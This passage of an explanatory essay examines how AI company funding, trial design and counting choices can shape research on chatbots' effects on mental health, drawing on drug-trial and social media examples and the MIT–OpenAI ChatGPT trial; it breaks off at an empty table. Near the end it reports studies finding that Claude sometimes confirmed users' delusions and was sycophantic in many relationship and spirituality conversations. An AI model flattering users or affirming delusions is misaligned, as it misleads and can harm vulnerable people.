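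| | Researchers using short trials | Researchers using long studies | Studies published | Studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| First generation with funding | 50 | 50 | 200 | 70 (35%) |
| Second generation | 75 | 25 | 250 | 65 (26%) |
| Third generation | 90 | 10 | 280 | 62 (22%) |

The company has not suppressed anything here, and more studies report harm than before it arrived. But the share reporting harm has fallen by more than half, so anyone who only counts studies will think the chatbot is probably safe. A careful reader could give more weight to the long studies, but by the third generation only 10 of those remain, down from 50.

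Holman and Bruner assume that the company's product is the worse option. If the company favoured the more accurate method, its selective funding would help the field. Their model shows that such funding can mislead honest researchers, but only evidence from real fields can show how common the conditions for this are.

### Ties between social media companies and researchers

Social media research is probably the closest field to chatbot research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and uses public records to identify links between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It counts funding, employment and collaboration with company staff that were recent enough for the journal's rules to call for disclosure.

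They found such ties for 49% of the papers. A reader could have identified a link from the paper itself in only 20%.

Only 21% of the authors had company ties, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. The researchers who published most often in these journals were the most likely to have ties, and those who wrote six or more of the papers almost always had them. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but companies may simply approach researchers who are already successful.

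Some of the editors and reviewers who decide what gets published also had company ties. Of the papers with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Of 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from this that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This is their least certain figure, because it depends on anonymous reviewers being similar to the few who gave their names.

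The definition of a tie is broad. A paper counts if just one of its authors has a tie, even if the money came from Google and the paper is about a Meta platform. But the public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data. Two of the study's four authors disclose minor links of their own, including accommodation at conferences that Google or Meta paid for.

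The study compared the topics of papers with and without ties, but did not test whether those with ties reached friendlier conclusions. Papers on mental health were about as likely to have ties as the rest, so there is no sign that the companies were steering researchers towards or away from that topic. Ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, much of which looks at why individuals share false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

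That pattern would suit a company that wanted to draw attention to its users rather than its design, but the study cannot show that the companies caused it. The study also compares only broad topics. A paper attributing teenagers' distress to their personalities and one attributing it to endless scrolling would both count as mental health research, so companies could favour one kind over the other without affecting the count.

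### Grants and advisers at AI companies

AI companies have begun to fund outside research on their products' psychological effects. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced up to $2 million for independent researchers, whose findings could inform the company's safety work. OpenAI's call for applications (2025) offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 and stated that a panel of internal researchers and experts would choose the projects.

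The call lists nine sample topics. Most concern how a chatbot should recognise people in distress or respond to them, such as how it should talk to someone who is grieving or whether it understands slang. The answers could make ChatGPT safer. But none of the nine topics covers whether months of regular use change a person's mental health, which is the question whose answer is most likely to hurt the company. Applicants could propose other topics.

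OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers, announced in September 2026, are better in this respect. The company invites research on how patterns of use relate to teenagers' development and on the effects of design choices. One criterion is that a project can produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies.

Other terms give the company more influence. Reviewers also consider how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, and they may favor research involving ChatGPT. Recipients must send an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. The company may therefore learn of a bad result long before the public does, although the requirement doesn't entitle it to change anything. A researcher who hopes for another grant may also feel pressure to write an update the company will like.

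OpenAI's legal and communications staff must approve awards from a separate grant program on youth and wellbeing for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. They don't approve the eventual findings, but industrial selection requires only that a company choose whom it funds. Communications staff have a reason to prefer applicants who are unlikely to embarrass the company, whether or not they act on it.

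Companies also recruit outside experts as advisers. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025), two academics who study technology, describe OpenAI's mental health advisers as "genuinely credible scientists" who give their advice in private. Such a group can do a lot of good if it talks a company out of a dangerous feature. But outsiders cannot see what the company asked or which advice it ignored, and the experts' reputations may reassure the public even if the company ignores them. If a company pays its advisers, they also have a financial tie that matters when they later publish or review research on chatbots. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their public data cannot reliably detect some links to companies, including consulting work.

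### Users' traits or the product's design

A company that studies harm can look for the cause in its users or in its product. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give two examples of social media research that focused on users. A Facebook study argued that users' own choices did more than the company's algorithm to cause polarization. More recent industry research argued that some of the harm from social media comes from people's negative beliefs about it.

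Anthropic's December 2026 study of Claude users also focuses on the users themselves, specifically how they approach AI and how much they use it. Its finding could help people use chatbots in healthier ways, but it provides little evidence about whether a differently designed Claude would be better or worse for the same people.

Users' traits and a product's design can also cause harm together. Suppose a chatbot that agrees with everything harms only people who are already prone to delusions. If everyone in a study uses that same chatbot, harm will appear to depend entirely on the user, because only the users vary. Researchers would have to vary the chatbot's design to discover that a less agreeable version harms nobody. The company is usually best placed to run that experiment, and it also has the most to lose from the result.

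### Would anyone else pay for the research?

The main defence of company grants is that they pay for work that would otherwise not happen. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for its mental health grants, and $2 million would cover only 20 projects at the maximum of $100,000. Some applicants may have had other options, but it is unlikely that all of the funded projects would have found money elsewhere.

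Company money can also produce results the company dislikes, as happened in the dairy industry. Johns and Oppenheimer warn against demonizing scientists "almost as a reflex" for having private funding. In the invented example above, the company's money first raised the number of studies reporting harm from 50 to 70.

Matias and Epps think small grants can do more harm than good. They define "grantwashing" as giving small sums to research that cannot succeed because the company withholds the necessary resources. They point out that the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. An underfunded study is likely to be inconclusive, which can make a real harm look doubtful. They also report from their own research that bereaved families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take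 its money. Accepting a grant may therefore keep a researcher from talking to some of the people who know most about the harm.

Their argument is strongest for studies that try to measure harm, because these need many participants. It is weaker for projects that interview patients or collect slang that a safety filter misses, which can be useful for $50,000. OpenAI's later grants for research on teenagers go up to $1 million, well above the median they cite, so their objection to grant size no longer applies to all of the company's funding. They also object that OpenAI withholds its records of how people use its products, and larger grants do not solve that.

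Company grants are probably worth having when they add to other research, especially if the researchers can publish whatever they find. They are more dangerous when they make up most of a field's funding, because newcomers will then learn the methods and questions that the companies prefer. Companies would avoid much of this problem if they provided the money but did not choose which projects it funds.

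### The limits of disclosure

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, but researchers often don't. In the social media study, 227 of the 295 papers declared no competing interests, but 42% of those had ties anyway. The share among all 295 papers was 49%, so readers could learn almost nothing from the declaration.

Companies' own disclosures can be just as incomplete. After criticism of the Global Energy Balance Network, Coca-Cola published lists naming 218 researchers and experts it had funded. Serôdio and colleagues compared these with the names of 907 people who had written papers acknowledging the company's money in the same period, and only 42 names appeared in both. Many of the 907 were probably co-authors who had never held a grant. The team surveyed the authors and removed such cases where they could, but 128 papers still had no author on the company's lists.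 They also found 38 academics on the lists who had declared no conflict of interest in their publications.

Both studies measured whether people disclosed their ties, not whether disclosure improves readers' judgement. Disclosure may not help much on its own, because readers can't learn from a funding statement how far to discount a result, and the statement itself can be hard to interpret. For example, a full disclosure by the Harvard nutritionists would have listed both the sugar industry and the dairy industry, which wanted opposite conclusions about fat.

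Industrial selection is even harder to disclose. Some of the cardiologists who adopted the quick test for heart drugs had no company funding, so they could truthfully have declared no conflict of interest while using a method that company money had made standard. A paper's funding statement also doesn't list the applicants the company turned down.

Disclosure is still worth requiring because editors and researchers can use it even when ordinary readers cannot. An editor who knows about an author's ties can look for reviewers who don't share them. Without funding statements, researchers would also lack most of the evidence on sponsorship bias in drug and food studies.

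## How the comparison is set up

Once a research team has a question and funding, it must decide what to compare the product with, how much and for how long people will use it, and who will take part. These decisions can determine much of the result before the study begins. Each can look like a routine technical choice, so readers who know who paid for a study may still not notice that its design favors the funder.

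### Antipsychotics that all beat each other

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined drug-company trials that compared newer antipsychotics, which are used to treat schizophrenia. They removed the drug names and doses from 30 abstracts and asked two doctors who did not know the sponsors which drug had come out ahead. The doctors picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs contradicted each other depending on the sponsor. For example, Eli Lilly's trials tended to favour its olanzapine over Janssen's risperidone, while Janssen's tended to favour risperidone.

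Two of the researchers then read the full reports for design choices that could have helped the sponsor, and dose was one of them. By the mid-1990s, studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Trials sponsored by its maker used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors' trials consistently used more, with some allowing up to 12 mg. Olanzapine doses were often too low, because several trials capped them at 15 mg when the most effective dose was 20 mg.

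Timing could matter as much as the dose. Doctors have to increase risperidone in steps, but not olanzapine. In a short trial, the drug that reaches its full dose first has more time to show an effect.

The choice of patients could also help a newer drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it. Including patients who had already tried it without success would make it look weaker, and the trial reports seldom stated whether such patients had been excluded. Some longer trials kept only the patients who had improved in the first weeks, which makes the later results hard to interpret.

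Some drug companies made success easier by aiming to show only that their drug was about as good as a rival drug. In two trials, the company's drug needed just over 60% of the rival's effect to meet that standard.

Heres and colleagues stress that nobody has proved these choices changed the results. Proving it would require repeating a trial without the suspect choice. The two researchers who looked for bias also knew who had sponsored each trial, so they may have found more of it where they expected it. Another reason for caution is that Oostrom found sponsored and unsponsored trials of psychiatric drugs were similar in dose and length.

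Some of the favorable results were probably correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and both more effective than quetiapine. Lilly was therefore probably right that olanzapine is more effective than risperidone, even if its trials were somewhat biased toward olanzapine.

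Public funding doesn't prevent uneven comparisons either. Olanzapine did relatively well in CATIE, a publicly funded trial of antipsychotics, but some critics attributed this to its higher dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that the average dose of one competitor, ziprasidone, was 30% below the level usually considered equivalent to olanzapine's.

Heres and colleagues suggest that a company could ask its competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's own drug. For a chatbot, the dose is roughly how long people use it each day, so a company testing its chatbot for harm could let an outside critic set that time.

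### Who did what in the MIT and OpenAI trial

The 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI involved the same kinds of choice. The Media Lab team conducted the trial while OpenAI separately analysed its usage logs, according to the two organisations' joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025).

The trial was not independent of OpenAI, however. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a collaboration, and the paper's main authors work at OpenAI. The two organisations jointly obtained ethical approval. OpenAI supplied the chatbot, and participants received ChatGPT accounts set up for the trial. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses the trial, notes that OpenAI also provided access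 to the conversation data. Participants received $100 for finishing. The announcement explains who did the work but not who paid for the trial.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Chance decided which of three versions they received:

- An engaging voice, with a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's default.
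- A neutral voice, which was more professional and emotionally distant.
- Text only.

The study also assigned conversation topics at random. Some people received personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the three versions with the three kinds of conversation made nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

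The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (use that resembles a compulsion). They measured loneliness and socializing from the start, but dependence and problematic use only from the end of week one. Asking people how dependent they are on a chatbot they have barely used makes little sense, but the later starting point included any dependence that developed in the first week, so the trial could not count it as a change.

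### What was randomized and what was not

The trial gives stronger evidence about the effects of different versions of ChatGPT than about the effects of heavier use, because participants were randomly assigned a version but chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum.

| Comparison | Randomized? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | After adjustment for time spent, voice users were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use |
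| Personal or open-ended conversations | Yes | After the same adjustment, people given personal topics were lonelier, but less dependent and with less problematic use |
| Heavy or light use | No | Heavier users were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent |
| Before or after the 28 days | No | On average, participants became less lonely but also socialized less |
| ChatGPT or no chatbot | Not tested | None |

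The advantage of voice did not hold at every level of use. People who spent longer with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than people who used text.

The link between heavy use and poor outcomes, which attracted much of the attention, is only a correlation. Time spent had a correlation of -0.22 with the change in socializing, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialized less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so loneliness may have led to heavy use, or something else, such as a breakup, may have caused both.

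The researchers acknowledged this problem. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the MIT researchers, cautions against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a separate study that surveyed people every four months. Emotional isolation predicted more social use of chatbots in the next survey, and more use predicted further isolation. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore increase each other, although that study did not randomize participants either.

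To test the effect of heavy use directly, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for, say, an hour.

The adjustment for time spent can hide harm even in the randomized comparisons. Suppose an engaging voice harms people only by keeping them talking longer. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 people given a neutral voice become heavy users, compared with 30 out of 100 given the engaging voice. Half of all heavy users become lonelier, as do a tenth of light users. The engaging voice then makes 22 people lonelier and the neutral voice 14. But if researchers compare heavy users with heavy users and light users with light users, the two voices look equally safe.

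OpenAI reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, but the analysis adjusts for time spent, so it could miss harm caused by longer use. This may matter here because, among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common group was the one with the engaging voice and no set topic. Phang and colleagues also published the average changes in each group without adjusting for time spent, so readers can compare both sets of results.

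In a later analysis of the trial, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from humans for discussing personal matters, but only when the conversations were personal. Because personal topics were assigned at random, this finding is probably better evidence of cause and effect than the link between heavy use and loneliness.

### The missing group without a chatbot

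Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial compares versions of ChatGPT with each other and cannot establish whether using it is better than not using it. If all nine combinations made people lonelier by the same amount, the comparisons would show no difference.

For the same reason, ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the average fall in loneliness. People who join a study when they feel unusually lonely often feel better a month later anyway. The season, the daily questionnaires or the prospect of $100 could also have affected how participants felt.

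Suppose average loneliness fell by 5% among ChatGPT users. If loneliness stayed the same in a group without a chatbot, ChatGPT probably helped. If it fell by 10% in that group, ChatGPT probably slowed people's recovery. The trial's data fit either possibility.

Phang and colleagues call a group that used no AI "a trivial baseline that we lack" and list its absence among the things they would improve. Paying another 109 people $100 each would have cost about $11,000, plus the cost of recruiting and supervising them.

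Other researchers have compared chatbot users with people given a different activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while others played word games. Both groups did their task an average of 6.6 days a week for three weeks, so the comparison was practical. The trial found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks.

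Comparing versions of a chatbot is still useful. The MIT and OpenAI researchers had preregistered questions about voice, personality and topic, and comparing versions of ChatGPT was the right way to answer them. A company deciding how warm its chatbot should sound needs this kind of evidence. But someone deciding whether to use the chatbot at all, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, needs the missing comparison with not using it.

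### Who takes part

The choice of participants can also determine which product gets better ratings. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in another. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had said they preferred to talk to the AI. A company that recruits enthusiastic users of its chatbot can therefore expect better results than one that recruits from the general public.

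The MIT and OpenAI trial probably had the opposite problem. Many people who become attached to a chatbot seek it out for company, whereas these participants were paid to use one, and most did little more than the minimum. Some had to discuss topics that may not have interested them. Phang and colleagues expect that this reduced the emotional use they observed. The study also excluded people under 18, so it has no direct evidence about teenagers.

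Only 39% of the people recruited completed the study, which creates another uncertainty. Dropout would make ChatGPT look better if people who disliked the experience were more likely to leave, and worse if people who were doing well lost interest and left.

### Short trials and temporary breaks

Four weeks may be too short to detect a harm that builds up slowly, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. If regular chatbot use made people steadily lonelier over two years, only 1/26 of the eventual effect would have appeared after four weeks. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a four-week trial would need 676 times as many people as a two-year trial. If 100 people per group were enough at two years, a four-week trial would need 67,600 per group.

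Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. Such a trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day.

Researchers sometimes try to get around the shortage of time by studying people who already use a product and asking some of them to stop. Many social media experiments work this way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) argue that these experiments can underestimate harm because problems like depression and polarization may develop over years, and a break of a few weeks is unlikely to reverse them fully.

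Asking people to stop using a product can make a harmful product look helpful. For example, someone might gradually lose touch with friends over three years of talking to a chatbot. If a researcher takes the chatbot away for a month, the friends do not come back, and the person also loses their remaining source of company. They may be lonelier at the end of the month than someone who kept using it. The researcher could conclude that the chatbot reduces loneliness, even though it caused this person's loneliness.

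A break can usefully show what happens in the next few weeks if a current user stops, but not what that person's life would have been like if they had never started. It is also hard to isolate one person from a product that everyone around them uses. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

### Finding a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000

A product can badly harm a small group while barely changing the average. OpenAI reports that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small group of users, and that its effects may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages. If 1 person in 1,000 went from 1 to 4, the lowest and highest scores on the trial's loneliness scale, the average would rise by 0.003 points.

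Suppose ChatGPT caused a serious mental health crisis in 1 user in 1,000. With more than a billion weekly users, that would be about a million people. But in a trial of 981 people, researchers would expect only about one case and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If they did see one, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused it.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group of a randomized trial:

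n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of people who have a crisis without the chatbot, and p₁ is the share with it. The number 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real. The required sample size depends heavily on how common crises are without the chatbot. The last column shows the cost of paying everyone in both groups $100, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

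| Crises without the chatbot | Crises with the chatbot | People needed in each group | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7,800 | $1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | $4.7 million |
| 10 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 | 163,000 | $33 million |

The first row is the easiest case, but it is unrealistic because people also have mental health crises without using chatbots. In the last row, researchers have to detect one extra case on top of ten that would have happened anyway. They would need about 326,000 people in total, more than 300 times as many as completed the MIT and OpenAI trial.

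Studying the people most at risk is more practical. If the chatbot harms only an identifiable 2% of users, one extra case per 1,000 users overall means that their risk rises by 5 percentage points, for example from 1% to 6%. A trial restricted to those people would need only about 210 in each group. Phang and colleagues similarly encourage researchers to focus on people with unusually heavy use. Identifying the right people in advance is difficult, and the company has the best data for doing so.

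### Ethics, cost and the shortage of non-users

Researchers have good reasons not to run the ideal trial. It would be hard to justify assigning vulnerable people to hours of daily chatbot use to see whether they get worse. Phang and colleagues also believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. This rules out secretly changing ChatGPT's personality for half of its users, even though such an experiment would be cheap and very large.

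Researchers can avoid most of the ethical problem by offering randomly chosen heavy users help to cut down, or by comparing the current chatbot with a version designed to be safer. Either design could show whether a practical change helps users, but not what would have happened if they had never started using chatbots.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for universities than for AI companies. A trial of 326,000 people would be far beyond most academic budgets, but it would need only about 1 in 3,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and OpenAI could invite volunteers through the product. The volunteers would not be typical of all users, but random assignment could still produce comparable groups.

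All researchers face a shortage of non-users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people unfamiliar with popular social media platforms are hard to find, and this is increasingly true of chatbots too. Studying new features partly solves the problem. Nearly 70% of participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so the researchers could observe many people starting to use voice, though not starting to use chatbots. Companies could run longer trials whenever they introduce a major feature, before most people have tried it.

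Independent research can have weaker designs than company research. Heres and colleagues found that many industry trials of antipsychotics met high methodological standards, while the nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group. Small trials can miss harms regardless of who funds them.

### Telling bias from ordinary limits

A design choice is stronger evidence of bias if it favours the funder and the researchers could easily have made a fairer one. For example, a trial might give patients too much of a competitor's drug even though earlier studies had established a better dose. Running a trial for only four weeks is weaker evidence, because long trials are expensive and researchers without a commercial interest also run short ones. Letting participants decide how much they use a chatbot is also weaker evidence, particularly when requiring heavy use might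 harm them.

The lack of a no-chatbot group in the MIT and OpenAI trial is harder to judge. Including one would have been fairly cheap, and without it the trial could not show that ChatGPT was worse than no chatbot. But the omission also prevented OpenAI from claiming the fall in loneliness as a benefit of its product. The researchers disclosed the omission and published the unwelcome link between heavy use and poor outcomes, so this looks more like a choice to study a narrow question than an attempt to hide harm.

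The adjustment for time spent is more worrying because it could hide harm from a chatbot that keeps people talking. Researchers often make such adjustments for innocent reasons, and one trial can't establish a pattern. But the same choices would be harder to excuse in OpenAI's next trial, because the company now knows about most of these limits and has the money and users to fix many of them.

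## What is measured and how it is counted

The most important number in a trial is the primary outcome, and in a usage-log study it is usually a percentage, such as the share of conversations in which somebody asks for emotional support. A company can make either number look better or worse without changing the underlying data.

### Outcome switching in medicine

Outcome switching means reporting a different main measure, or primary outcome, from the one named in advance. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), by An-Wen Chan and four colleagues, compared the plans of 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in the mid-1990s with the articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

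In a typical trial, the articles gave too little detail on 65% of the harm outcomes, compared with 50% of the outcomes on whether the treatment worked. The articles were more likely to report a harm fully if it was statistically significant, so researchers seem to have favoured striking results as well as those that made the treatment look good. When Chan's team asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 42 of the 49 who replied denied having any, although the documents showed otherwise.

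The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked 67 trials as five leading medical journals published them in late 2015 and early 2016, and reported its results in 2019. In 58 of them, the team found discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes that were serious enough to send the journal a correction letter. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without declaring them. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

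Researchers can have good reasons to change an outcome, such as finding that a questionnaire confuses people, so COMPare accepted changes that the researchers had declared. Researchers outside companies also switch outcomes, and the 2017 Cochrane review found no difference between industry trials and others in how researchers selected outcomes to report. But a team with a commercial interest knows in advance which results it would prefer to keep.

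Researchers studying chatbots and wellbeing can easily switch from one outcome to another, because loneliness, mood, dependence and time spent with friends are all reasonable to measure and may change in different directions. The MIT and OpenAI trial named its four outcomes in advance, so readers can check whether it reported the same ones. OpenAI describes no such plan for the analysis of chat logs that it published alongside the trial, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose those outcomes after seeing the results.

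### Different standards for benefits and harms

Researchers also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they report an effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that studies involving Meta used different standards for benefits and harms. In one Meta study of benefits to users' wellbeing, the threshold for a significant result was a p-value (the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance alone) below 0.1, instead of the usual 0.05.

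Studies of Meta's possible effects on the 2020 US election were much stricter. In one, people who stopped using one of its platforms voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. Because the researchers had tested many outcomes, they adjusted for chance findings, which gave a q-value of 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. This q-value means that if they had accepted this result and every stronger one, they should have expected about 7.6% of those results to be false positives.

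The election result would have counted as evidence that Meta's platform changed how people voted if it had been judged by the wellbeing study's standard. Even after the adjustment, its value of 0.076 was below that study's threshold of 0.1.

The adjustment was good practice, and the looser treatment of benefits is the weaker part of Meta's record. The studies also had different teams and aims, so nobody may have chosen a threshold to get a particular result. Across many studies, however, such a difference would make even a product with no effect look good. Suppose a company tests ten unrelated benefits at the 0.1 level, and ten unrelated harms with an adjustment that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. If the product has no effect, the company has a 65% chance of finding at least one benefit and a 5% chance of finding at least one harm.

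The starting point of a measurement can matter as much as the threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study of the fact-checking notes that users of X, then called Twitter, can add to misleading posts. The researchers measured how much a note reduced engagement after it appeared, and found a meaningful effect. But most sharing happens before a note appears. In an invented example, people share a false post 900 times before the note appears and would have shared it another 100 times without the note. If the note halves the later sharing, it reduces sharing by 50% after it appears but by only 5% overall.

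### How a usage-log study works

OpenAI's part of its 2025 project with MIT is a good example of a usage-log study, because Phang and colleagues describe the method in detail. It has four steps:

1. Choose a sample. OpenAI studied people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in late 2024 and analysed only conversations in English. One group consisted of heavy users, defined as anyone who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on any day of the study. The other was a random sample of voice users.
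2. Define the categories. The researchers wrote questions for 25 classifiers. Five covered broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 covered narrower signs, such as a user seeking emotional support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".
3. Run the classifiers. A language model reads the conversation along with one of the questions, and answers yes, no or unsure. To save computing power, OpenAI ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had already found something. If the broad classifiers missed a conversation, the narrow ones automatically recorded a "no".
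4. Count the answers. For each user, the researchers calculated the share of conversations in which each classifier had answered yes. They could then compare heavy users with the random sample.

No employee had to read the conversations, which protected users' privacy and made it possible to study millions of chats.

OpenAI found that the vast majority of conversations had none of the emotional content it was looking for. The detailed analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For most of these users, most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations or none. The top tenth of users had conversations flagged regularly, and a few had more than half of theirs flagged.

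OpenAI has published three different totals for this study. The announcement by OpenAI and MIT refers to nearly 40 million "interactions". In the copy of the paper on OpenAI's website, Phang and colleagues give over 4 million conversations in the abstract and over 3 million in the main text. A later version gives over 3 million in both places, so that is the best figure to use. It also mentions roughly 36 million classifications, which are probably the "interactions" in the announcement. That is about 12 classifications per conversation, which is plausible because every conversation goes through the five broad classifiers and only some go through the other 20.

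The study also followed heavy users over time. The share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. The selection method could have made this trend look better than it was, because people entered the heavy-use group on one of their busiest days. If they were also unusually emotional that day, their later conversations would tend to look calmer regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this selection method may have biased what they observed.

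Usage logs can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about causes. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice makes people more emotional. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice.

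### What the companies have found

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations as affective, or 131,484 out of about 4.5 million. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The researchers excluded conversations about writing stories and other content, and they counted roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages. These rules are sensible, since someone drafting a love scene for a novel is not seeking companionship from Claude, but each rule lowers the count.

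In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional reliance on ChatGPT. If those rates still hold among the more than one billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, about 700,000 people are in the first group and 1.5 million are in each of the others, though some are probably in more than one group. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers.

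In a January 2026 study, Anthropic rated about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 on how severely each could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was reality distortion, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion, which occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe distortion of values occurred in about 1 in 2,100 and severe distortion of actions in about 1 in 6,000.

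These rates depend heavily on which severity levels the researchers count. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, and mild cases in about 1 in 60. Mild, moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 1 in 46. A company that wanted to reassure people could report only the severe cases, and a critic could report the total. Anthropic published the figures for every level.

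The rates also depend on which conversations go into the total. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the study found almost no potential for this kind of harm. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 9.5%. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even if the rate in relationship conversations stayed the same.

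In April 2026, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* reported that users sought advice about what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of conversations. Anthropic describes this as a study of 1 million conversations, but the 6% is a share of the about 639,000 left after the researchers filtered the sample for unique users. Users asked for guidance in 37,657 of these, which is equal to 3.8% of the full million. If the filter kept one conversation per person, someone who used Claude once counted as much as someone who used it all day.

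The 2025 study counted only conversations with an emotional or psychological purpose, whereas the 2026 study also counted questions about money, careers and the law. The rise from 2.9% to 6% therefore does not show that personal use of Claude doubled in a year.

Several of these findings reflected poorly on the companies that published them. Anthropic reported that the potential for moderate or severe distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it could not determine why. It also found that Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise) in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. OpenAI must have known that reporters would multiply 0.15% by its number of users. The studies are therefore more than advertising, but a company that publishes bad news can still choose the honest counting method that makes the problem look least serious.

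### 1.9% of messages or 15% of conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced what the company called the largest study to date of consumer use. The study classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, which many readers took to mean that people rarely bring their personal lives to ChatGPT.

On 29 November 2026, the *New York Times* reported a very different figure from an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with it. According to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026), the document put requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations. Nearly half of those requests concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, which would be about 7% of all conversations. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reported the same figures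 in Italian.

The table lists these figures alongside the others. Almost every row differs from the rest in what the researchers looked for, what they counted, or both.

| Source | What the study looked for | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
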